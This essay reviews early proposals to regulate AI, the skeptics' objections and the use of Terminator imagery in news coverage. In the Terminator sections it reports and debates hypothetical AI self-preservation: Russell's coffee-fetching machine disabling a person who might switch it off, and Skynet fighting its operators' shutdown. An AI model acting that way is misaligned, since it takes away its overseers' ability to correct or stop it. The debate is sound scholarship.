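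Musk said that governments usually regulate only after bad things happen and the public protests. Companies then resist, and it takes many years for an agency to start work. He said society can survive that delay with cars, aircraft, drugs and food because they harm some people but don't destroy civilization. With AI, he said, a government that waited to react would be too late.

This argument is strong if the first serious accident could be too severe to recover from. If smaller accidents come first, regulators can learn from them, as they did in aviation, and rules written earlier may address the wrong risks. Musk gave the governors little evidence about which was more likely, beyond saying he had seen the most advanced AI.

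Musk did give them an example, which GeekWire describes. An AI told to raise the value of a portfolio full of defense stocks might send a passenger jet over a war zone and anonymously tip off the fighters below that an enemy plane was coming. As in his 2014 spam example, the AI would act without malice. Musk was thinking of the Malaysian airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014, but stressed that he did not believe AI had caused that.

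Musk's second argument was about competition. He said that companies have to race to build AI because any that don't will be crushed by those that do, and that shareholders would question a company that slowed down. He argued that only a regulator could tell "all the teams in the game" to pause, then let them continue once it was convinced that this was safe. His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which he thought even committed libertarians would not want to abolish. According to Rindels, in *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future*, he answered the fear that companies would leave the country by saying that some might "squawk" and threaten to, but that Boeing had stayed in the United States despite regulation. Musk opposed overregulation in general, as Morris (2017) also reports in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*.

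A power to hold back every company until officials are satisfied comes close to licensing. But when Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, asked what should happen first, Musk gave a more modest answer: the government should set up an agency to gain insight into the research, and write rules afterward. "Right now the government doesn't even have insight," he said, according to Rose Law Group Reporter's *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*. He predicted that people would be extremely afraid once they were aware, "as they should be" (Domonoske, 2017). NPR's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that Ducey had been surprised that Musk wanted regulations "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". An agency that began by studying the field would partly meet that objection.

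Musk kept to this version the next month on a call about Tesla's earnings, which Korosec (2017) quotes at length in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*. He distinguished insight from oversight, saying the government should first understand what was going on and then decide which rules were appropriate. He said he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI, and this time he did not mention a pause. He did not explain on either occasion how the agency would get its insight, though Altman's periodic demonstrations would have been one way. The state governors he had spoken to the month before could not create the agency he wanted, because a federal agency needs an act of Congress.

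### Scherer's certificate

The most complete scheme of the period came from Scherer (2016), a practicing lawyer. His article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, took Musk's remark at MIT as one of its starting points. Scherer also cites an earlier call for rules than Musk's or Altman's, a Slate article by John Frank Weaver that urged early legislation in September 2014, a month before Musk spoke. But Scherer found very little law written for AI, apart from some state laws on driverless cars and drones.

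Scherer thought AI would be harder to regulate than earlier dangerous technologies. Developers need little visible equipment, and dozens of people in different countries can work on one project. They may combine components that others designed separately, and outsiders may be unable to detect a harmful feature in the result. People also disagreed about what "artificial intelligence" meant. But large corporations were doing more and more of the work, and Scherer, like Altman, thought this made regulation feasible.

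His proposed law, the Artificial Intelligence Development Act, divided AI regulation among three branches of government. Legislators would set the goals, because voters elect them. A new agency with expert staff would define AI, subject to the legislators' approval, and certify systems as safe. Courts would decide who pays when a system hurts someone.

Certification would be voluntary. A company would first test its system in a closed environment, perhaps with no network connection and no access to equipment such as a 3-D printer. It would then give the agency its test results and the complete source code. This requirement was much stricter than Altman's, which let companies keep their methods secret. The agency's staff would run their own tests and apply published standards on matters such as the risk of physical harm, whether the system's goals matched human interests, and whether people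 could keep control of it. They could also limit a certificate to certain uses. Systems that had been on the market for a year before the law passed would normally be exempt.

A company could sell an uncertified system, but it would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if it had been careful. Liability would be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any company in the chain. For a certified system, the victim would have to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

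Suppose a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian and causes $2 million of harm. One company wrote the driving software, another built the car, and a third runs the taxi service. If the software has no certificate, the pedestrian only needs to prove that the software caused her injury. She can collect the whole $2 million from one company, such as the carmaker, which must then sue the other two for their shares.

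If the software has a certificate, she has to prove that somebody was negligent, for instance that the software company knew its program missed people in dark clothing and sold it anyway. If she cannot, she loses the case. If she wins because of a design flaw, the agency publishes a report like those that follow American air accidents. If all three companies are insolvent, she can claim what they still owe her from a fund the agency runs.

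If the taxi company had altered the certified software so that the car braked less often, the court would hold a hearing before the trial to find the point at which the car had departed from the certified version. The software company and the carmaker would keep their limited liability, and the taxi company would face strict liability.

If the taxis injure ten people, with damages of $2 million each, and only two can prove negligence, the companies owe $20 million without a certificate and $4 million with one. They would gain by spending up to $16 million on getting certified. But the other eight victims would get no compensation, and a certified company would save less by preventing an accident than an uncertified one. The scheme therefore depends heavily on how good the agency's tests are.

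Liability is also a weak defense against the disaster that Altman and Musk feared. A company can lose no more than it owns, however much damage its system does, and after a large enough catastrophe no one would be alive to sue it. Scherer acknowledged that rules applied after the harm might fail in such a case. He wrote that if AI posed a catastrophic risk, the country might need something like the Food and Drug Administration's system for new medicines, which companies may not sell without its approval. He presented his own plan as a middle course and listed other options, including compulsory insurance and a requirement to publish an AI system's code.

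He also left the definition of AI to the future agency, much as Altman had left his checkpoint undefined. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute until 2015, commented on drafts of both proposals.

| Proposal | Who would regulate | What would trigger the duty | What the duty would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2015: monitoring | A new US agency, with similar rules in other countries | Working on SMI | Periodically show regulators what the systems can do |
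| Altman, 2015: safeguards | The same agency | Passing a checkpoint, not defined | For example, isolated computers, human approval of each self-improvement step and outside code review |
| Altman, 2015: the first SMI | The same agency | Building the first SMI | Give it rules to do no harm, detect other SMI and otherwise leave the world alone |
| Musk, 2017: first step | A new federal agency | Not stated | Not stated; presumably, let the agency see current research |
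| Musk, 2017: later rules | The same agency | Taking part in the race to build AI | Pause until regulators are convinced that it is safe to proceed |
| Scherer, 2016: with a certificate | An expert agency under goals set by legislators, with courts deciding claims | Applying for certification | Hand over source code and test results; pay for harm caused by negligence |
| Scherer, 2016: without a certificate | Courts, under the same law | Harm from an uncertified system | Pay for the harm even without fault, with each company liable for the full amount |

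## Why did most experts and officials reject regulation, and how have their reasons held up?

Most of the prominent researchers and officials who responded to the warnings between 2014 and 2017 saw no need for broad new rules on AI. They thought that the danger was too distant, that nobody could define what the rules would cover, that rules would slow useful work, that existing agencies could cope, and that talk of doom distracted people from nearer harms. By late 2026, the belief that dangerous AI was centuries away had held up worst. The objections that rules would be hard to define and would slow useful work have held up better, because they don't depend on how soon dangerous AI arrives.

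The evidence that these critics were a majority comes from public statements rather than a count, and the critics were less independent of one another than the news coverage suggested. The robot builder Rodney Brooks, the law professor Ryan Calo and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI all publicly disagreed with Musk in the weeks after his 2017 speech. All three had helped write a 17-author Stanford University report the year before, which included a policy chapter titled *Prospects and Recommendations for Public Policy* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016).

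### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist at Baidu. In February 2015, around the time of Altman's first post, he said in a Splinter interview, *The case against killer robots*, that he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He argued that in a few hundred years Mars might have crowded cities where pollution kills people, but that nobody yet knew enough about those cities to help them. Ng thought that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and said he did not know "how to productively work on that".

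His evidence came from machine translation. By then, programs had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need new ideas. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he used the Mars line again at a conference in March 2016.

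Brooks had made a longer case in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (November 2014), which Robohub republished. He compared AI to flight. People had built winged aircraft for more than a century, but researchers had only recently managed to land one on a branch, as birds routinely do, and they had needed new mathematics as well as faster computers. He wrote that with spectacular luck, the next 30 years would bring AI with "the intentionality of a lizard", and that an AI capable of successful malevolence would most likely take centuries.

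Brooks also cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's, and throughout that period forecasters tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that nobody knows when it will arrive. That is as good a reason to distrust a forecast of centuries as it is to distrust a promise of human-level AI by a certain year.

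Stuart Russell answered both men in October 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argued that the right time to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as how far off the problem is. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068. He also called Ng's analogy false, since nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies were spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

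The asteroid analogy shows that some distant problems can't wait, but it is a weaker reply to Ng's point that he would not know where to begin. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path. In 2015 nobody knew how the first very capable AI systems would work, so a detailed safety law written that year might have regulated the wrong kind of program. Ng's argument was therefore a better objection to early legislation than to early research.

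In 2026 the timetable looks very different. AI models now beat human baselines on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which published its first report in 2016, asks a new panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report, published in November, concludes that AI is already transforming mathematics and software development, which people had believed to be beyond its reach (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). The report adds that few people had predicted this even five years earlier, and that risks "once seen as pure science fiction" are now emerging.

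The first panel had taken a different tone, writing that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He stretched the sentence a little by reading a remark about robots from films as a denial that human-level AI could exist at all. His explanation, that researchers were uniting against a perceived attack, was only a suspicion. But he was right to ask for the panel's evidence for such a sweeping claim.

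Parts of the skeptics' case have held up better than the dates they predicted. Constantin (2026) writes in the *Stanford AI100 report* that AI developers are now running short of new, high-quality data, so their systems evidently still need far more text than a person does, as Ng observed. Robotics supports part of Brooks's case, since the 2026 panel lists embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body) among the field's open grand challenges. But neither problem has limited AI as much as the two men expected. AI systems do mathematics without learning it the way a child does, and they find serious security flaws in software without a physical body.

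### A tool without wishes

Brooks made another argument that did not depend on dates. He held that an AI that meant people harm would need intentions and a deep understanding of people, and he saw nothing in deep learning that would provide either. A deep network, he wrote, could label a photograph "cat" without knowing that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. He thought the robot with the most will of its own in the world was perhaps the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner from his former company iRobot. It would circle a dirty patch until the sound of dirt in its suction system died down, but it did not know that humans existed, let alone that the dirt had anything to do with them.

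Others argued that AI would not necessarily share human instincts. Russell quotes Yann LeCun of Facebook, who said that AI would have no drive for self-preservation unless engineers built one in. He also quotes the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, who thought that stories of machines seizing power projected "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

Russell replied with Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep itself running, even if it has no instincts. Brooks doubted that this would make a machine dangerous, because he thought a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals set by people would have to understand that it was causing those people problems. Russell answered that the program might understand this perfectly well but have no reason to protect something people value if its designers left that out of its goal.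 Becoming more capable does not change a program's goal, just as a self-driving car does not start refusing certain addresses because it has become a better driver.

Russell has the stronger argument, because knowing what people want is different from wanting it too. But his argument is about machines that pursue a fixed objective, a design he called the standard model of AI and wanted engineers to abandon. A system that reliably did what people meant would be much closer to the tool that Brooks described. Today's chatbots are better than a Roomba at working out what people mean, so AI no longer lacks the understanding that Brooks thought it would need to do harm on purpose. Testers have to find out whether a particular system acts on that understanding, and a testing rule could require them to do so before release.

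### What would the law apply to?

The Stanford panel's main legal objection was that "attempts to regulate 'AI' in general would be misguided", because AI has no clear definition and its risks vary so much. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes this sentence and agrees with it. In 2016 "AI" covered spam filters, chess programs and automatic braking software for cars. A law broad enough for all of them would burden spam filter makers with precautions meant for cars, while a law that listed particular techniques would miss any invented later.

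Quartz's *Not even brightest minds in artificial intelligence can tell you* observed that Stone and colleagues, despite their expertise, had found no way to regulate AI in general. But they noted that the United States regulates industry by industry, and wrote that "new or retooled laws and policies will be needed" for AI's widespread effects. They did not want these laws to be simply "more" or "stricter".

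After Musk spoke to the governors in 2017, Brooks told TechCrunch that a regulation is pointless unless it changes something in the world. "Tell me, what behavior do you want to change, Elon?" he asked in the interview, which a blog reposted as *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017). He thought that people who had watched DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat champions at the board game Go had wrongly concluded that it could do just about anything. If Musk wanted to talk about regulation, Brooks suggested starting with the self-driving system in Teslas. He said the same to an audience at MIT, according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*.

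The question was fair, and Musk had no detailed answer on safety standards. But he had told the governors that an agency should first gain insight into current research. Requiring companies to disclose their research to regulators would change what they do immediately, even if the danger were decades away. Brooks's dilemma is therefore a weak argument against disclosure, though it is a strong one against safety standards for machines that nobody has built.

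Russell argued in his article that the risk was real, but he did not answer the objection about definition. A legislator could agree with him completely and still not know what to put in a bill.

The problem has become somewhat easier since then. Constantin reports that Michael Wooldridge, the Oxford professor who chaired the 2026 panel, said powerful general-purpose AI tools had become "an everyday reality, used by millions of people". When the same model can write software, summarize a contract and explain a blood test, it is harder to argue that each risk belongs to a separate field. Frontier development is also concentrated in a small number of American and Chinese organizations, according to Smith. Legislators could regulate developers who train models with more than a stated amount of computing power, without having to define intelligence.

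But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and it may become less reliable. The 2026 panel expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. If the panel is right, a dangerous system could fall below a limit set for the models of 2026, while a large but harmless one would exceed it. Legislators can now say fairly easily whom they want to regulate, but not exactly what makes a system dangerous. Altman left the same gap when he didn't define his checkpoint.

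### The price of rules, and of fear

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gives a yearly Luddite Award for what it considers the worst anti-technology ideas and policies. ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees that December and invited the public to vote online. The "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", who included Musk and Hawking, won in January 2016 with 27% of the vote. Hawking was also among the campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, who had a separate nomination. The 27% share doesn't measure public opinion, because anyone could vote online and there were ten choices.

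ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, made a serious argument that doomsday scenarios frighten policymakers and the public, and so erode support for research and adoption. ITIF warned that panic could discourage public and private investment. Atkinson thought the country should speed up AI to raise productivity and wages. He granted that Musk and Hawking were not themselves Luddites and that hardly anyone invested as much as Musk in AI research, including research on safety. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar point in 2017, when he said that people who argue against AI are arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis of the sick. This is the strongest form of the objection that regulation does harm. If driverless cars would save lives, a rule that delays them by a year would also lead to deaths that the cars could have prevented.

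ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* complained in February 2016 that ITIF was using an insult in place of an argument and got most of its funding from a handful of technology companies. It also pointed out that the original Luddites smashed machines that really did threaten their livelihoods. These are fair complaints about the award, but they don't show that Atkinson was wrong about the economics.

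Russell disputed the economic argument against regulation. He asked whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity", and argued that an industry can lose more from an accident than from precautions. Between 1991 and 2010 the world added about a tenth as much nuclear capacity per year as it had just before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. This gives his argument some support, though high building costs also held nuclear power back. Supporters of nuclear power blame some of those costs on safety rules, so opponents of regulation can use the example too.

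ITIF's fear about investment has not come true. The 2026 panel calls spending on AI infrastructure unprecedented in scale and speed, and reports fears of a financial bubble. The public has become less welcoming of AI data centers, which American voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, according to Constantin. But data centers also strain energy and water supplies, so those votes are weak evidence that Hawking's warnings turned the public against AI.

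Binding rules may still have drawbacks, and the 2016 panel looked to privacy law for evidence of them. AI100's *Guidelines for the Future* cites a study by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan that compared four European countries with the United States. In countries with strict and detailed rules, such as Spain and France, companies concentrated on avoiding fines, which discouraged both innovation and strong privacy protection. In Germany and the United States, the law set vaguer goals but required a lot of transparency and was meaningfully enforced. Companies there hired privacy specialists, consulted outsiders and adapted as technology changed.

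The panel used this study to argue against "tougher" regulation, but five countries are a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides privacy law. The finding also supports one kind of regulation over another, rather than no regulation. The kind it supports, with broad duties, openness and credible penalties, somewhat resembles Altman's plan for periodic demonstrations to regulators.

The harm from a delay depends on what AI would deliver in the meantime, and the 2026 panel's findings on this are mixed. AI is shortening the time that scientific research takes. But its economic effect does not yet appear in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and the panel concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way". A short delay might therefore have done little harm to the economy so far, but a great deal of harm to patients if it held up a useful drug. Delay is a good objection to raise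 against any particular rule, but it isn't enough to decide whether to regulate AI in general.

### Leaving it to existing agencies

The Obama administration published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on October 12, 2016, after holding public workshops and requesting comments, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The commenters generally thought that existing regulation, adapted where necessary, was enough for AI, according to Morgan Lewis' *Smart Regulations* (2016). The administration did not push for broad regulation either, according to Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016). People choose whether to answer such requests, and many who do have a stake in the outcome, so the commenters' agreement is weak evidence of what experts in general believed.

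Even so, the reasoning was sound. Aviation regulators already know how aircraft fail, and that knowledge still applies when a computer does more of the flying. A new AI agency would understand neural networks but would have to learn about aircraft, brakes and medicines from scratch. The White House did recognize that the government would need technical experts.

Researchers also had a voluntary alternative to regulation. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017, they drew up 23 principles for beneficial AI. Over 1,200 AI researchers later signed them, as did Musk. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that such principles are not enough if nobody puts them into practice.

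Pinker was more confident, and thought the "culture of safety in advanced societies" would eliminate the serious risks of AI, so there was no need to dwell on them. Russell replied that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out what could go wrong and finding ways to prevent it. Agencies also depend on such warnings, because they can hardly adapt their rules to a danger that nobody has described to them.

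Relying on existing agencies still makes sense for AI in a car or an aircraft, but it works less well for a general-purpose model that belongs to no single industry. The 2026 panel names cybersecurity as a major area of risk, both because people may abuse AI and because powerful systems may themselves cause harm. It also concludes that fakes are now so convincing that people can no longer assume photographs and recordings are trustworthy evidence. Neither problem is clearly the job of an aviation or medicines regulator. According to Smith, the panel finds AI governance fragmented, with little agreement among states about where it should go. That does not prove that the single agency Altman and Musk wanted would have done better, since it might have spent ten years preparing for the wrong problem.

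### Jobs, privacy and weapons

Many critics thought the public was worrying about the wrong thing. Obama told Wired in October 2016 that most people were asking, "Well, is my job going to be replaced by a machine?", and not spending much time on the singularity, the point at which machines would improve themselves beyond human control (quoted in World Economic Forum, 2016). Ng also considered jobs the bigger worry and expected AI to displace workers much faster than industrialization had displaced farm laborers. The Stanford panel worried more about the side effects of helpful products, such as the loss of privacy, than about evil AI.

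In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Etzioni called Musk's view "alarmist" and said it confused science with science fiction, but he acknowledged valid concerns about weapons, jobs and privacy. Calo went further in an essay quoted in The Irish Times' *Sorry Elon Musk machines will not win* (2017), writing that claims of a coming apocalypse came almost exclusively from people with no formal training in the field, such as Musk, Hawking and Bostrom. That description doesn't fit Russell, who pointed out that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky, all founding figures of computing or AI, had raised concerns too.

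Legislators have limited time, so a dramatic but remote danger could distract them from more immediate, less dramatic ones. It is hard to know whether this happened, because nobody can observe what Congress would have done about privacy if Musk had never warned about AI. The early proposals did not require legislators to choose between near and distant dangers. The research list attached to the 2015 open letter covered both, and an agency with access to current research could have investigated both.

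Russell went further and argued that present and future harms have a common cause. In his example, social media companies gave their programs the goal of getting more clicks, and the programs learned to manipulate what users wanted. He believed the consequences for democracy had been disastrous, which is much more contested. But the mechanism, a misaligned goal, is the same one he feared in a superintelligent system. If he is right that the harms share a cause, research on one problem should help with the other.

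The critics also disagreed about which harms deserved attention. Etzioni considered weapons a valid concern, but ITIF had nominated people who wanted to ban autonomous weapons for its Luddite Award. By November 2026 the Stanford panel was describing military AI as "a transformative force in active conflicts".

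## Why did news stories illustrate AI risk with the Terminator?

Editors put the Terminator on stories about AI because software is hard to photograph, the film was famous, and killer robots attracted clicks. Researchers disliked the picture, some because they thought it spread fear of something that would never happen, and others because they thought it made a real danger look ridiculous. A few writers defended the comparison because the computer that commands the film's robots attacks people to protect itself, which is close to what researchers worried about AI predict.

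### A face for AI risk

In James Cameron's 1984 film *The Terminator*, an American military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity. It later sends an android back in time to kill the mother of the man who leads the survivors. The android, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, has a metal skeleton and glowing red eyes under its human skin. Most of the film is a chase, and Skynet stays off screen.

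Newsrooms were using pictures of the Terminator before Hawking and Musk said anything about AI. In November 2012, BBC News used one to illustrate *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied*, which announced the founding of CSER, the Cambridge centre. The centre also planned to study biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change. Huw Price, a philosopher and co-founder, said he was worried about "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us".

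Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collected similar headlines that month on the university's blog Practical Ethics, including one about a "Terminator centre". He gave four reasons for them. Staid old Cambridge investigating wild future threats makes a good story. Journalists illustrate ideas with images their readers already know, even when the researchers have clearly explained that the threat is different. Newsrooms copy one another, and each copy distorts the story a little more. Journalists also get their own idea of AI from these pictures, which leads them to use the same pictures again. The image was already old by then, but sequels in 1991, 2003 and 2009 had kept it familiar.

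Sandberg thought the pictures made the subject look silly. People quickly judge from surface features whether a message deserves attention, and they dismiss anything that resembles a message they already find silly. He saw no easy remedy. Researchers could use a bland phrase such as "reducing the risk of intelligence excursions", but then neither the public nor the people who award grants would care.

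### From the open letter to *Dark Fate*

The January 2015 open letter was similarly bland, but some newsrooms made it dramatic. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked CNET and the BBC for presenting the letter as a call to protect humanity from machines and to rein in research. Neither outlet had quoted anyone who helped write it. A headline could evoke the Terminator without a photograph. The magazine complained that headlines like those of CNET and the BBC conjured up "skeletal androids stomping human skulls underfoot", much like the opening of the second Terminator film.

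Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, told Popular Science that the letter was meant partly to calm the hysteria in the press. He said that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. Some journalists had turned a request for research into an alarm, but Popular Science went too far the other way and made it sound as though hardly anyone involved was worried. When Musk announced his $10 million gift, the magazine added a note admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

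Reporters also used the film as shorthand for the argument about AI risk. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) summarized Musk's fear as machines becoming smarter than people and turning against them, and referred readers to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This shorthand is quick and easy to understand, but it leaves out why the machines would turn against people.

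In 2019, when *Terminator: Dark Fate* came out, BBC News' *Why Terminator* reported that AI researchers were dreading the sequel. Yoshua Bengio said that the films did not fit how engineers build AI systems, and that superintelligent AI was very far off. Edward Grefenstette of Facebook said, "The reality is, that's not going to happen." News outlets had used stills from the films to illustrate even small technical advances. Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath said she skipped such stories as she would advertisements, and Neil Lawrence of Cambridge assumed they were clickbait. Bryson wanted journalists to photograph the cubicles where people develop AI instead, because it is "just a technology that people use to do things". The reporter called this a fair point, but asked readers whether they would have clicked on the story without its killer robot photo.

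Stuart Russell disliked the picture for nearly the opposite reason, since he thought the danger was real. In 2019 he told Danny Fortson of The Times of London that he would not give an interview "until you agree not to put a Terminator on it". Fortson found this slightly ironic, because Russell had helped make a film about killer drones. He also admitted that his newspaper had just illustrated a review of Russell's book with a Terminator robot.

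Good alternatives to robot pictures are hard to find. The Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?* describes Better Images of AI, a London organization that commissions artists to draw AI without robots and lets anyone use their work. The Guardian seems to have used some of these pictures. But an Oxford researcher who recommended the collection said none of its pictures had suited a healthcare client.

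### Robots, hatred and a sudden awakening

The worried researchers objected that the film gets the danger wrong. Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* identifies up to three misconceptions behind the typical headline about Hawking and the rise of the robots. The first is that AI becomes dangerous when it becomes conscious. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. The second is that an AI must be evil to be dangerous, when misaligned goals are enough. The third is that it needs a robot body. With only an internet connection, it might outwit financial markets or pay people to do work whose purpose they don't know.

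The institute uses "goal" in a narrow sense, in which a heat-seeking missile has the goal of hitting its target. The missile is dangerous even though it has no feelings.

Yann LeCun also rejected the film, but concluded that there was little to fear. In their September 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Orangutans, for example, are highly intelligent but live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun expected AI to have no survival instinct because it never went through natural selection.

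Russell replied with a small mathematical model, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A machine gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby may switch it off first, and the machine has a button that disables the person. If the chance of being switched off is 5%, the machine delivers the coffee 95% of the time when it leaves the person alone and every time when it presses the button. Pressing the button is therefore the best plan, as it is for any chance above zero, even though the machine feels no hatred and has no instinct to survive.

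LeCun answered that nobody competent would build such a machine without safeguards, just as nobody would build a car without brakes. In the model, a penalty for harming people could be such a safeguard. If the coffee gains the machine 1 point and harming a person loses it 10, pressing the button gains it only a twentieth of a point, so it leaves the person alone. Russell did not dispute that, but argued that engineers often give systems the wrong objective. His example was again social media, where Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks, as LeCun had mentioned. LeCun took the same change as evidence that people can correct an objective once they notice a problem.

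Bengio thought the dispute was mainly about whether people could reliably give machines the right goals. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when human existence was at stake. He added that this was quite different from the Terminator scenarios in the media. LeCun had argued against a motive that Russell never relied on, and a reader who knew only the film would not have understood what the two men disagreed about.

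### The case for Skynet

In 2022 a writer using the name skluug published the essay *AI Risk is Like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not*. It opened with a March 2021 podcast in which the host, Matthew Yglesias, asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the danger in *Terminator 2* was real. Piper replied that AI risk did not look much like the film, and that stories about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on the subject.

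Skluug pointed out that Skynet does not hate anyone. In the first film, a soldier explains that it "saw all people as a threat" and decided to exterminate them. In the second, its operators panic at how fast it is learning and try to shut it down, and Skynet fights back. In both accounts, Skynet resembles Russell's coffee machine, which disables a person who might switch it off. Skluug suggested that critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a computer program compares humanity to a plague.

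The essay also accused researchers of bad strategy and some dishonesty. In skluug's view, people find the film silly largely because it shows an AI exterminating humanity. An expert who says the real danger is nothing like the film, then describes an AI that might exterminate humanity, will seem confused or evasive. Skluug quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who thought the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* had helped win political support for tracking real asteroids.

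Yglesias defended the comparison in April 2022 in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, but he thought the relevant part of the story was the nuclear war, which happens off screen, rather than the android. He read the first film as a case of misaligned goals, in which people tell a computer to eliminate threats and it identifies everyone as a threat. He dismissed the BBC's observation that AI was a long way from controlling a body, because a computer could fire a missile without one.

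Yglesias also drew a policy lesson from the films. In the second, the heroine tries to prevent the war by destroying the research behind Skynet, but in the third, she has only delayed it. Although he took the films seriously, Yglesias opposed a national ban on AI research, the strictest kind of regulation, because he thought it would similarly fail by passing the lead to China. He wanted research on making AI safe instead.

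American defense officials also used the Terminator to talk about autonomous weapons. General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke in 2016 of a "Terminator conundrum", meaning what to do about machines that could decide to kill. Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary at the time, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists used a picture of a Terminator to illustrate *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, in which Reynolds (2023) warned that talk of Terminators could encourage an arms race and draw attention away from the software that armies already used to process data and choose targets.

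Skluug and Yglesias were right about the plot, at least on Skynet's motive, but a news photograph shows only a metal skeleton with red eyes. A reader who sees it above a story about Hawking will more easily imagine a robot with a gun than a computer that resists correction. The film is misleading in other ways too. Skynet becomes dangerous when it becomes "self-aware", while Russell's machine needs no awareness. The film also gives the humans a chance of winning. Intelligence Explosion's *Not Built to Think About AI* had warned in 2011 that stories need a fight either side could win, so they are a poor guide to what a far more capable opponent would do. Skluug accepted this point about superintelligence, but thought it made the real danger "worse than Terminator".

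### What the newspapers printed

Many people in AI believed that this sort of coverage had turned the public against them. In *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, Garvey and Maskal (2020) named this belief "Terminator Syndrome" and tested it. They used a Google program to score the emotional tone of news from 1956 to 2018, and found no support for the claim that coverage was negative. They thought the belief itself did harm, because it could discourage scientists from talking to journalists and the public.

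The result fits an earlier study that relied on human readers. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched the more than three million articles The New York Times had published since 1986 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic and marked any specific hopes and fears. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

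One of the fears was loss of control, which Fast and Horvitz illustrated with "Skynet". The share of AI articles that mentioned this fear more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s. AI articles had also become much more common since 2009, so regular readers saw it more often than the share alone suggests. "Doomsday" was among the keywords most closely linked with AI from 2010 to 2015. But the fear was still rare, with only 231 mentions in three decades. That count is rough, because a paragraph counted if just one of the three workers saw the fear in it.

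Both studies can be right about the general tone even if researchers such as Russell were right to complain. Most AI stories were about products, companies and discoveries, and many were hopeful. In a sample of mostly British newspaper articles, *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* found that 78 of 90 stories about AI in health were positive and four were negative. People who worked on superintelligence would mostly have noticed the few stories about that subject, which were the most likely to include a picture of the Terminator.

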